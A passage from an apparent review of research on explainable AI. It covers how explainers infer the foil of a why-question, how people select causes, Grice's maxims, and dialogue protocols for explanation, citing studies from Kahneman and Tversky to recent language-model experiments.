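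The contrast can also show why someone is asking. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, give the example of Belgium, where 61% of people aged 15 to 64 had jobs in 2006. Someone who had expected the EU average of 64.4% is surprised and wants to know what they overlooked. Someone who compares the figure with the EU's target of 70% wants to improve it, so the answer has to cite a cause that somebody can change. Two rejected loan applicants can have the same foil, approval, and still need different answers. "Your age" may be enough for an applicant who is merely puzzled, but not for one who wants a loan next year, because she can't change her age.

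Some questioners want to know what two cases have in common. Weber and Van Bouwel give the example of asking why John and Peter both stole something. If a user asks why a program labelled two very different pictures "Bee", a method that looks only for differences will not find the answer.

### Clues from the background and the wording

Listeners can use more than the question itself to work out which alternative the questioner has in mind. In *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010) had people explain a sequence of events and varied the background conditions. The background affected how often people gave explanations based on a mechanism and how often they gave ones based on a purpose. They later argued that people infer the relevant alternatives from context.

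This is only indirect evidence about foils. Changing the background also changed what the participants knew, and an explanation can switch from mechanism to purpose without a new foil. If someone asks why blood circulates rather than not circulating, we can answer that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. In van Fraassen's terms, these answers have the same contrast class but different relevance relations.

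*How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings* provides more direct evidence. In its scenarios, two things played equivalent parts in a physical event. Adding a formally irrelevant contrasting situation changed which one people named as the main cause.

The wording of a question can also affect which alternative people consider. Hilton describes experiments by Ann McGill on why students chose chemistry. People usually explain a roommate's choice by something about the roommate, and their own choice by something about chemistry. The difference shrank greatly when McGill made the focus explicit, as in "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?" This suggests that people had been comparing the roommate with other students when explaining the roommate's choice, and chemistry with other subjects when explaining their own.

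Similarity is another possible clue. Lipton thought that a contrastive question makes sense only if the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, and Miller suggests that people could use this similarity to work out the foil. Miller thinks that if a program labels a picture "Crow" and a user asks why, the user is more likely to have a magpie in mind than an emu.

### An experiment on inferring the foil

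Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, compared similarity with expectation. They wrote 15 vignettes, three versions of each of five short scenarios, and recruited 200 people in the United States. Each person read all 15 vignettes but answered only one of four questions about them, choosing from three options each time.

| Group | People | Question | Correlation with foil choices |
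|---|---|---|---|
| Foil selection | 51 | What did the questioner mean? | – |
| Prior expectation | 49 | What do you think could happen next? | 0.58 |
| Closeness | 48 | What do you think is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| Hindsight expectation | 52 | What do you think could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

In the window scenario, the foil selection group learned that Sally had opened the window and that someone had asked why. They then chose between readings of the question, each with a different foil. The prior expectation group did not know what Sally would do. Besch and Gerstenberg calculated the share of each group that chose each of the 45 options, then correlated the two groups' shares.

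Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for prior expectation. All three together accounted for 72%, and closeness made no clear contribution once the other two were included. Hindsight expectation was also the best predictor in a separate analysis of individual choices. Closeness did somewhat better there than treating the three possible foils as equally likely, and prior expectation did worse than that baseline.

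Learning the outcome matters because it tells the listener something new about the situation. In one version of the window scenario, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would help but opening the window would not. Before anything happens, either of them might act. Once Sally opens the window, we can infer that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour. It then seems less odd that she acted, but odd that she chose something that wouldn't work. The most likely foil is therefore that she would turn on the air conditioning.

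Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people infer a foil by considering what a questioner would find surprising once the outcome is known. The correlation of 0.82 is weaker support for this than its size suggests. The hindsight group's question, "What do you think could have happened instead?", is close to a paraphrase of the foil question, since both groups knew the outcome and chose an alternative to it. The hindsight group also gave its own view of what was possible and was not asked what would surprise someone else.

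The experiment also does not confirm Miller's view that people are good at inferring foils. The questioners were fictional, so no choice was right or wrong, and participants often disagreed. Besch and Gerstenberg used cross-entropy to measure how well the choices of one half of the participants matched those of the other half, where a lower score means a closer match. The score was 0.86, not much better than the 1.10 that would result from treating the three options as equally likely.

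Participants were also given a list of foils, while a real listener has to think of some. They read the questions, so they could not hear which word the questioner stressed, though stress can change the foil, as in "why did *Sally* open the window?" and "why did Sally open the *window*?" Besch and Gerstenberg told them to assume that the questioner knew everything they did. This assumption rarely holds for a user and an AI system, and none of the vignettes involved an AI system.

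### The same test on language models

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the vignettes and questions to four language models. They collected 50 answers to each question from each model, which was allowed to output only the letter of an option.

| Model | Vignettes in which it matched people's most common foil | Cross-entropy with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 1.75 |
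| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 2.63 |

Random guessing would match people's most common choice in about five vignettes, so the two small models did barely better than chance. The gap between Llama and GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much with only 15 vignettes.

All four models had a worse cross-entropy than 1.10, the score for treating the options as equally likely. However, when people are divided, this measure severely penalises a model that gives the same answer nearly every time, even if that is the most common human answer. An explainer that has to choose one foil needs the most likely one, so the number of matches is more relevant.

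The models' foil choices were also only loosely related to their own judgements of what could have happened instead. These judgements accounted for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's foil choices, 31% in Llama's, 16% in Mistral's and 3% in Qwen's, compared with 67% for people. Besch and Gerstenberg infer that the models do not reach their choices the way people do, and suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil.

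These results may not apply to current systems. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the four models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not first reason in words about what the questioner might have expected.

### Ways for software to obtain a foil

Software can **ask the user**, replying to "why?" with "rather than what?" The answer is useful in itself because, as Miller notes, a foil shows which part of the system the user doesn't understand. But asking takes time, which someone working with a rescue robot may not have. It also works only if users can name a foil. An applicant who doesn't know that the bank could have offered her a smaller loan won't ask why it didn't.

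A system can offer a menu of foils, since choosing from a list is less work than putting a foil into words. For Miller's arthropod program, three buttons would cover every other label. For a classifier with a thousand labels, the designer has to leave most of them out, so the foil a user has in mind may be missing. A menu of labels also leaves out foils that involve other objects or other times, so the applicant who is thinking of her neighbour would need a separate entry. Users who had no particular alternative in mind may pick one because it is on the list, and get an answer to a question they didn't have.

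One method is to assume that the user has the model's second most likely output in mind. Foil trees do this by default, and it requires no effort from the user. It works well if there are only two outputs and the user is thinking of the other one. Otherwise it may fail, because the second most likely output may not be the one the user expected.

Suppose the arthropod program labels a picture "Bee", with "Fly" as its second choice, and explains that the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. If the user expected a beetle, the contrast still holds, because beetles also have no stinger and two wings, but the explanation leaves out the difference in the number of eyes. If the user expected a spider, the comparison with a two-winged animal doesn't fit, because spiders have no wings.

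The method for finding pertinent negatives defaults to the closest label. Besch and Gerstenberg's results give reason to doubt that closeness alone identifies the alternative a user has in mind, though they measured how close alternatives seemed to people rather than distances between inputs.

An explainer can avoid guessing by answering for every possible foil, but this makes the explanation longer. For the bee, three separate answers would list ten differences. Merging them into one gives the full list of causes that the foil was supposed to shorten.

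An engineer may want that list, but other people may be worse off with it. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether explaining what such agents do is helpful. He found no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

A system can predict what the user expected and use that as the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), for example, predict the choice a person would probably make on the same task. Miller suggests inferring likely foils from what is abnormal about a case, or from users' gaze and gestures. Predictions need data about people, and gaze tracking means watching them. The Sally example also suggests that a prediction should take the actual output into account, because what someone would have expected beforehand may not be what puzzles them now. Any single prediction will still be wrong for some users. Besch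 and Gerstenberg's participants disagreed about three-sentence stories even though they all had the same information.

A wrong guess can be hard to notice, because the answer may be true and relevant to the subject, as Sutton's was. Miller stresses that the explainee has to understand what the foil is, so software that guesses should name the foil in its answer: "This is a bee rather than a fly because it has a stinger and four wings, not two." A user who was thinking of a beetle can then say so. In a conversation, the software could start with a quick guess and ask about the foil only if the user objects. A bank that explains its decision by letter can't correct a wrong guess this way, so it has to ask for the foil on the application form or cover several foils in the letter.

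## How people choose a few causes out of many

Even the right foil can leave several causes to choose from. All five features in Miller's table distinguish a bee from a spider, and real events have far more than five causes. Bebb and Beebee point out in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* that sending an email depends on electricity flowing to a laptop as well as on somebody clicking "send". Hardly anyone would mention the electricity when explaining why the email went out.

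Philosophers call the choice of a few causes out of many the causal selection problem. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, notes that most of them followed Mill in thinking that only practical interests could settle the choice. Lewis dismissed the principles behind the choice as "invidious discrimination". Software would have little to learn from if everyone chose in their own way, but Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, argues that psychologists have found regular patterns in these choices, and that many serve a purpose.

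### Undoing an accident

Several of the experiments asked people what they would change in a story to undo its outcome. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) told students about a Mr Jones, who died on his way home when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car at a junction. In one version, Mr Jones had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. The students then completed the sentence "If only ..." as his family might have.

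| What students changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left | 2 | 16 |
| What he did at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager being there | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

The counts add up to 65 and 62, slightly more than the 62 and 61 students in the two groups, but they still show clearly that students often changed an unusual event to a normal one and rarely did the reverse. Nobody wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction a few seconds earlier, although it was very unlikely that the two vehicles would meet at that moment. A low probability is therefore not enough to make people pick out an event.

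The event people wish had gone differently may not be the one they would call the cause. Kahneman and Tversky remark that surprisingly few students removed the teenager from the story, though his driving is the natural answer to why Mr Jones died. The choice also depended on whose side people took. In another version of the story, 68% of those speaking for the teenager's relatives removed him, compared with 28% of those speaking for Mr Jones's relatives.

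### Unusual events, deliberate acts and broken rules

In 1986 Hilton and Ben Slugoski applied a similar idea to explanation, proposing that people consider what they and their listener both regard as normal, and cite whatever departed from it. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because it had faulty seals, but also because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. Every launch takes place in oxygen and most shuttles have sound seals, so people cite the seals. If a fire broke out in a factory that keeps its air free of oxygen, they would cite the oxygen.

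Later experiments showed that this preference depends on how the causes combine. If an effect needs both of two causes, people favour the less usual one. If either would have been enough and both were present, they favour the more usual one. Woodward discusses a formula by Thomas Icard and colleagues that predicts both results:

strength of C = P(C absent) × N + P(C present) × S

N is the probability that the effect would not have happened without a cause C, and S is the probability that adding C would bring about the effect. Suppose that a fire in one forest needs both dry leaves and lightning, that the leaves are dry 80% of the time, and that lightning strikes on 10% of days. In a second forest, either lightning or a campfire is enough to start a fire, and people light campfires on 40% of days.

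| Situation | Cause | N | S | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fire needs both | Lightning | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| The fire needs both | Dry leaves | 1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Either is enough, and both happened | Lightning | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Either is enough, and both happened | Campfire | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

According to Woodward, the formula fits much of the experimental data but not all of it. The reversal matters for software. Suppose a bank's model rejects anyone with either a low income or a past default, and an applicant has both. People tend to cite the more common feature in such cases, so a program that always cites the rarer one would do the opposite.

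The evidence that people prefer recent causes is weaker. The psychologists Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram asked participants to imagine that they were teachers setting an exam. Those who believed the students had already studied chose easier questions than those who believed the students had yet to start. This fits the idea that people more readily imagine the later of two events happening differently, since a teacher who sets the exam after the students have studied would then expect more of the blame for a bad result. But the participants didn't have to explain anything. When Hilton and colleagues asked people to rate explanations, a recent event had little advantage over an earlier one of the same type.

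Control and intention had larger effects. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told people about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious; she later died. Three of the four things that delayed him were outside his control, such as heavy traffic, and the fourth was his decision to stop at a bar. Wherever the bar came in the story, people overwhelmingly chose to undo that decision. They were less inclined to undo an action that circumstances had forced on him, such as stopping because of an asthma attack. In one of Hilton and colleagues' stories, a car crashed on an icy road. People thought the source of the water explained the crash best if someone had sprayed the road on purpose, less well if someone had wet it by accident, and least well if the water came from a storm.

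People also single out whoever broke a rule. In another story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a secretary's desk, leaving the secretary without one to write down an important message. Only the assistant was allowed to take pens, and people rate the professor as more of a cause. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) found in *Causal superseding* that one person's violation can also make other people seem less of a cause. In later experiments, two members of the team found the same kind of effect with malfunctioning objects, so moral blame can't be the whole reason. They think a violation makes people consider what would have happened without it.

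Another approach is to measure how close a cause came to being decisive. Hana Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a committee votes 11–0, five other members would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. In an experiment where teams counted triangles in pictures, this measure predicted people's ratings of each player's responsibility better than simply comparing the outcome with and without that player. The measure doesn't help choose among the five features of Miller's bee, because they all score 1.

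### Selection as comparison

The philosopher Germund Hesslow argued in 1988 that people select causes by making comparisons. He held that we explain why an object has a property that the things we compare it with, its reference class, lack. We leave out any cause that they share with the object. Lightning explains a forest fire if we compare the burning forest with the same forest a day earlier, but drought explains it if we compare the forest with others that lightning struck but did not burn. Lipton later developed a similar theory, apparently without knowing about Hesslow's.

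This links several of the experimental findings, because an abnormal event contrasts with the normal case and a broken rule contrasts with the ideal, and both contrasts are on Hilton's list. It also accounts for a well-known example by the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which four people explain the same road death differently. A doctor cites haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning, because each has a different comparison in mind. Schweder (1999), in *Causal explanation and explanatory selection*, similarly treats the reference class as reflecting what the questioner and the explainer already believe.

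But someone still has to choose the reference class, and the comparison may leave several differences. Hesslow thought the best explanation points out the most differences, which would make many explanations long. Comparison also doesn't explain why people prefer to cite a person who sprayed the road over a storm, since either would make the road different from a dry one.

### One cause or two

According to Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, people prefer explanations that fit their existing beliefs, cite few causes and account for many facts. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about Cheryl, who is tired, has gained weight and feels sick. People thought pregnancy explained this better than a combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a stomach virus. But they may just have been choosing the more probable explanation, because three separate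 problems rarely occur together.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, used invented diseases to separate simplicity from probability. Participants imagined they were doctors treating an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that each cause one. When participants were not told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the more satisfying explanation.

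In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many aliens had each disease. They were not told how many had two diseases at once, but could work it out. If 268 of the 750 aliens have one disease, 280 have another and the two are independent, then about 750 × (268/750) × (280/750) = 100 aliens have both. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, so in this case the two-disease explanation was twice as likely. Eight groups of 18 students each saw a different set of numbers. In a third experiment, 108 new participants saw a series of individual aliens, with and without each disease, in proportions matching four of these sets.

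| Aliens with each of the two diseases | Likelihood of two diseases compared with one | Chose one disease (second experiment) | Chose one disease (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1/15 | 94% | 96% |
| 195 and 214 | 1.1 times | 89% | 59% |
| 250 and 220 | 1.5 times | 61% | – |
| 268 and 280 | 2 times | 67% | 56% |
| 610 and 620 | 10 times | 39% | 41% |

People did respond to the numbers, but many still chose the single disease when it was much less likely. Lombrozo estimated that the students in the second experiment behaved as if they had started out thinking one disease about four times as likely as two (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6), and had then used the numbers more or less correctly. This factor describes the group as a whole, not a threshold at which each person switches. On the fitted curve, students would split evenly when two diseases were about five times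 as likely as one.

Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the preference for a single disease, since the 69% of students who could calculate a joint probability when asked were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose two diseases. But the preference nearly disappeared when participants didn't have to do the calculation. In a fourth experiment, where two diseases were 1.5 times as likely as one, Lombrozo told some participants that about 73 aliens had both. Only 17% of these participants chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the second experiment.

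People don't always prefer fewer causes. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred a single cause most strongly when explaining two independent effects, and modestly when two causes were needed together to produce one effect. Under another arrangement of causes, they preferred the complex explanation.

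Researchers also count causes in different ways. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* notes that they had usually counted every cause an explanation cites. Later work counts only unexplained causes. If depression has given someone insomnia and a poor appetite, an explanation of their tiredness and weight loss can cite all three conditions but have only one unexplained cause, the depression.

### Limits and comparisons in explanation methods

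Most explanation methods, including LIME and counterfactual methods, select features by limiting the length of the explanation. Short explanations also suit conversation, where speakers should give no more information than the listener needs, according to a rule proposed by the philosopher Paul Grice. But a length limit doesn't determine which features to keep. Methods usually keep those with the largest scores, even though a cause can have a large effect without being worth mentioning, as oxygen does in a fire.

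Some methods also take account of how unusual a feature is, though their designers may not describe it that way. The equal scores for Miller's bee came from switching features off with values that no animal has. Suppose SHAP instead takes the replacement values from one of the table's four animals, each with the same probability. The features that differ from that animal then share the credit equally: two for a fly, three for a beetle, five for a spider and none for another bee. The average scores are:

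| Feature of the bee | Animals in the table that share it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 1 of 4 | 0.26 |
| Four wings | 1 of 4 | 0.26 |
| Five eyes | 2 of 4 | 0.13 |
| Six legs | 3 of 4 | 0.05 |
| Compound eyes | 3 of 4 | 0.05 |

A program limited to two features would now mention the stinger and the wings, as a person probably would. The improvement comes entirely from the choice of comparison, as Hesslow's account predicts. For a loan, the designer would have to decide whether to compare the applicant with all applicants or only with those the bank approved. These scores still measure only how common a value is, not whether the applicant could control it or whether the bank broke a rule by using it.

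### Predicting what a person would find relevant

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tried to learn from people what to select for an explanation. They tested this with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right 85.2% of the time. LIME picked out the ten words that mattered most to each prediction, and the software highlighted them in the review.

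1. **Ask people about a few examples.** Participants looked at ten reviews. Some wrote down the words they considered important, while others said whether they agreed with the words that LIME had highlighted.
2. **Train a second model on their answers.** This was a logistic regression, and it predicted whether a person would consider a given word relevant, including words that nobody had been asked about.
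3. **Apply it to new explanations.** The software greyed out any highlighted word that the second model predicted a person would find irrelevant.

In the first study, 118 people each judged 20 new reviews with the model's help. One group saw ordinary LIME explanations, and the other two saw selective explanations based on their own answers. The selective explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, although people felt they understood the model better and found it more useful. They also found the task more demanding, probably because they had to do the first step themselves. People who wrote their own words gave only 11 different ones on average, and the most common were all positive. As a result, the software often greyed out useful words such as "best". People who responded to LIME's words approved 52 on average.

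For the second study, which had 161 new participants, Lai and colleagues pooled the answers of the people who had responded to LIME's words. These participants didn't have to give opinions first, and everyone in the selective groups got explanations from the same second model. When each person judged a random sample of reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% with ordinary explanations to 81.8% with selective ones, and agreement with the model's wrong predictions fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. Selective explanations again brought no significant gain on the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first study.

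Half of the reviews in these tests were ones the model had misclassified, compared with its usual error rate of 15%. The reported figures imply that people agreed with its correct predictions about 94% of the time with ordinary explanations and 95% with selective ones. If people behaved the same way at the model's usual error rate, selective explanations would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%, a smaller but still useful gain.

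The gain may come from the earlier participants' knowledge of film reviews rather than from understanding the model. When the model was wrong, greying out irrelevant words raised the share of the remaining highlights that pointed to the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%, so the explanations contained some of that knowledge. The studies measured how well people felt they understood the model, not whether they could predict what it would do.

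Later research has examined what makes a selection useful. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) distinguished the number of features in an explanation from how well they match the user's beliefs, and proposed that the value of a selection depends on this match. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) modelled which of a character's beliefs people cite to explain an action. A belief's causal relevance to the action predicted how people ranked the beliefs better than its accuracy or informativeness did. This is a reason not to select causes only by how well they agree with the user's beliefs.

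### Whether software should copy these preferences

Some of these preferences look like mistakes, and software that copied them could mislead people. In Lombrozo's third experiment, participants also estimated how common the diseases were. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, those who still chose the single disease thought that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose two diseases estimated 8%, close to the true figure of about 7%. A simple explanation may therefore distort what people believe about the facts. Kahneman and Tversky expected people who reason by imagining scenarios to overlook outcomes that build up through small changes. If a bank's model rejected an applicant for forty small reasons, citing only the largest two would mislead her about why she was rejected.

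Selecting what the user considers relevant carries a further risk. In the test with wolves and huskies, someone who thinks that snow doesn't help to tell them apart would mark it as irrelevant. The software would then grey out the one feature that reveals the classifier's fault. Lai and colleagues recognise that different tasks need different selections. They propose, but did not test, highlighting the features that an engineer looking for errors would find surprising and the features that a loan applicant can change.

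Some of these preferences are well justified. Woodward argues that the cause people select is often the best one to act on, as the seals were for Challenger, though he accepts that people sometimes select the wrong one. Simplicity can also be a reasonable guide when probabilities are unknown. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) point out that diseases are generally rare, so a patient is usually more likely to have one than two. Software often has the relevant probabilities, and the fourth alien experiment suggests that people will use them if the software states them directly.

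Showing every feature doesn't avoid the problem either. Lai and colleagues cite research by Helena Vasconcelos and others, who found that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. If an explanation is hard to use, many accept the answer. Those who do read a list of 100 features will probably remember only a few, chosen by the same preferences but with less knowledge of the model than its designers have.

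This is a good argument for short explanations, but not for choosing their contents as people would. A program can cite just two causes, choose them to suit the user's purpose, and offer the full list to anyone who wants it. Lai and colleagues greyed words out instead of deleting them partly because leaving causes out can make an explanation less true to the model. Their participants only judged reviews, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed a greyed-out word that revealed a fault.

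## Explanation as a conversation

Hilton pointed out in 1990 that explaining always involves someone who explains something to someone else. After a program chooses which causes to cite, it still has to present them to a person who may already know them, misunderstand them or disagree.

Hilton divides explanation into two stages. The explainer first looks for the most probable cause, then adapts the answer to a particular question and listener. For example, cold weather on the day of Challenger's launch stiffened its rubber seals. Someone explaining the disaster can cite the seals if the question is about the shuttle's design, or the weather if it is about the decision to launch that day.

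Two of Hilton's experiments show why the stages need separate tests. In one, people read that a hammer hit a watch and the watch broke. After learning that the hammer was part of a routine factory test, they still believed that the blow broke the watch, but found this explanation less informative and less relevant. In the other, a man with lung cancer blamed the factory where he worked. After learning that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, people also became less sure that the factory was the cause. A method that checks only whether an explanation is true would detect the problem with the factory explanation but miss the problem with the hammer explanation.

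### Grice's maxims

Paul Grice proposed four maxims that speakers follow when they cooperate in a conversation. Hilton argues that a good explanation satisfies all four. A bank's software could break any of them when it explains a rejected loan application:

| Maxim | What it asks of the speaker | An explanation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "Your income was too low", when the model had relied on the postcode |
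| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs, and no more | A list of scores for 100 features |
| Relation | Be relevant | "You needed £15,000 more income", when the applicant asked why the bank approved a neighbour who earns the same |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "DTI: −0.31", to someone who has never heard of a debt-to-income ratio |

The maxims can conflict. Early in the Challenger investigation, the explanation "something about the booster rocket" was quite likely to be true but too vague to be useful. More precise explanations were more informative but also more likely to be wrong.

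Irrelevant detail can also do harm. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study when the researchers told people the facts had been picked at random. Apparently, people had assumed that anything they were told must matter. A long list of minor features could similarly make the main reason for a rejection seem less important.

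There is also evidence that people adapt explanations to what the listener knows. Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, gave participants a police report about George, who was facing an assault charge after a school fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a researcher posing as someone who knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to pick an unusual cause that they thought the listener didn't know about, so the same event got different explanations.

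Listeners' judgements fit this too. In another experiment, people found "John had money in his pocket" a more informative explanation of why he ate at a restaurant if they already knew he was hungry.

To do the same, software needs some record of what its user knows, though not necessarily an elaborate model of the user's mind. Horton and Gerrig suggest in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production* that speakers keep track of shared knowledge largely through ordinary memory, so a log of what the software has already told the user may be a reasonable start.

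### Explaining and arguing

Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar found that most of the statements people make while explaining back up a claim. In their example, "The water is hot because the central heating is on," a listener who already knows that the water is hot hears an explanation, while one who doesn't hears an argument that it must be hot.

Users of AI systems often have reason to doubt the output, so a statement meant as an explanation may be taken as an argument. "This is a bee because it has a stinger" explains the label to someone who accepts it, but to someone who thinks the animal is a wasp, it is a poor argument, since wasps have stingers too. Software that can only explain the label cannot defend it or withdraw it.

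The philosopher Douglas Walton wrote formal rules for dialogues that combine explanation and argument. He paid particular attention to how they end, because a listener may sincerely say that she understands and be wrong. His solution is an examination, in which the explainer asks questions that require the listener to apply what she has learned. For example, a bank could ask an applicant whether £5,000 more income would have been enough for approval. Another rule lets the explainer stop for practical reasons, so that requests for explanation don't go on forever.

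AI researchers had wanted explanatory dialogue since the days of expert systems. According to Gilbert's *Explanation and dialogue*, the first such systems showed users an edited record of their reasoning, which helped programmers find errors but was of limited value to most users. Researchers then tried to let the user and the system negotiate the topic. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, from the early 1990s, kept a model of what the user knew and how expert they were. It asked the user questions and updated the model based on their answers and their requests for clarification. Cawsey tried it with only a few people and did no formal comparison.

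### A protocol based on transcripts

Walton's rules describe an idealised conversation. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, derived theirs from 398 real explanation dialogues. An earlier paper, *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018), describes the sources:

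| Source | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| US Supreme Court hearings | 145 |
| Interviews in which the same journalist questions different people | 88 |
| Judges talking to a chatbot in the 2016 Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots | 68 |
| Public question-and-answer sessions on the website Reddit | 50 |
| Interviews with Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister | 30 |
| People talking to Eliza, an early chatbot that mostly asks questions | 17 |

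The researchers labelled the parts of each transcript by hand, for example as a why-question, an explanation or a counter-argument. They then worked out which parts could follow which. The resulting protocol allows these moves:

- **Opening.** The explainee asks a question, or the explainer offers an explanation unprompted.
- **Explaining.** The explainer answers a question or asks for clarification. The explainee can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the explainer said.
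- **Arguing.** A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation. The two sides can accept a point, counter it or explain further, and then return to the explanation or stop.
- **Ending.** A question about a new topic starts a new dialogue.

The team tested the protocol on players of Ticket to Ride, a game in which people compete to build railway routes between cities. Software used an eye tracker and the opponent's moves to predict where the opponent would build, and the player could discuss the predictions in a chat window. One dialogue went like this:

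| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| Begin explanation | The agent reported that the opponent was looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and would try to extend it to Kansas City. |
| Return question | The player asked whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh. |
| Further explain | The agent predicted a path from Pittsburgh through Atlanta to Houston, because the opponent had looked at it repeatedly. |
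| Begin argument | The player disagreed and named El Paso. |
| Affirm argument | The agent agreed that the opponent was now looking at El Paso, and predicted a route there from Little Rock through Dallas. |
| End argument | The argument ended, and the dialogue with it. |

The protocol determines which moves are allowed, but not whether the agent was right to agree. Here the player could check this because the screen also showed where the opponent was looking. A loan applicant who argues with a bank's software usually has no comparable evidence.

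Fourteen people took part, and 96 of their 101 dialogues followed the protocol. In the other five, players combined moves in ways the protocol doesn't allow, such as starting an argument right after asking a question. But a hidden researcher wrote the agent's messages and kept to the protocol, so only the players could break it. Madumal and colleagues compared the protocol's structure with Walton's model, but they did not compare the two with users or measure how well players understood the explanations. Their result shows that people can comfortably talk to software in this way, but not that they learn more by doing so.

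The choice of transcripts also matters because 263 of the 398 dialogues came from interviews and court hearings, where questioners often challenge the answers. The conversations with chatbots contained hardly any argument. None of the six sources was a system built to explain its own decisions.

The protocol has no equivalent of Walton's examination and treats the explainee's acknowledgement as the sign of understanding. In five of the six sources, dialogues most often ended with an explanation, so some had no final acknowledgement.

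### Building an explanation together

In Hilton's model, the explainer finds the cause and then fits the answer to the listener. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) go further in *Explanation as a Social Practice* and argue that the explainer and listener construct the explanation together. They object to Miller's description of explaining as a transfer of knowledge because what needs explaining is a "moving target", often unclear until the conversation is under way.

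Suppose an applicant asks why the bank considers her income too low. She mentions that half of it comes from freelance work, and the bank's software replies that the model counts only salaries. Now she wants to know why freelance income doesn't count. It might not have been possible to predict this question from a profile of her drawn up beforehand, because she only thought of it after the software's reply.

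Rohlfing and colleagues describe two processes that make this possible. Monitoring means watching for signs of what the other person has understood. Scaffolding, a term from research on how adults help children learn, means giving just enough support for the next step and removing it when the learner no longer needs it. The explainee contributes to both by showing where she is confused and what she wants to know.

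Rohlfing and colleagues also sketch a formal model. Let C(t) be the explainee's understanding at time t. The explainer can't observe C(t) directly, so estimates it as M(C(t)) from what the explainee says and does. Let G(t) be what the explainer wants the explainee to understand. At each point the explainer compares G(t) with M(C(t)) and tries to reduce the difference. G depends on t because the goal can also change, as it did when the applicant mentioned her freelance work. They leave open how to estimate someone's understanding and how to measure the difference, which are the parts a programmer would most need.

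Rohlfing and colleagues take their evidence mainly from research on other kinds of conversation. In an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors on a joint task as pairs who could. Rohlfing and colleagues accept that researchers still have to test whether such findings hold for explanations.

People can construct only part of an explanation together when it concerns an AI system's decision. The applicant can use the conversation with the software to settle which question to answer and in how much detail, but the causes of the rejection were fixed before the conversation began. An explanation that gives a different cause is wrong even if the applicant accepts it.

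### Language models as explainers

Madumal and colleagues used a hidden researcher partly because language software at the time was limited. Language models can now answer follow-up questions in ordinary words, without a programmer writing rules for the dialogue. It is less clear how well they detect what a listener has understood.

*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Participants talked to the model for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, black holes or the stages of sleep. The researchers instructed the model to act as an explainer. For one of the two groups, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and instructed it to use both. They analysed data from 277 of the 300 people who completed the study.

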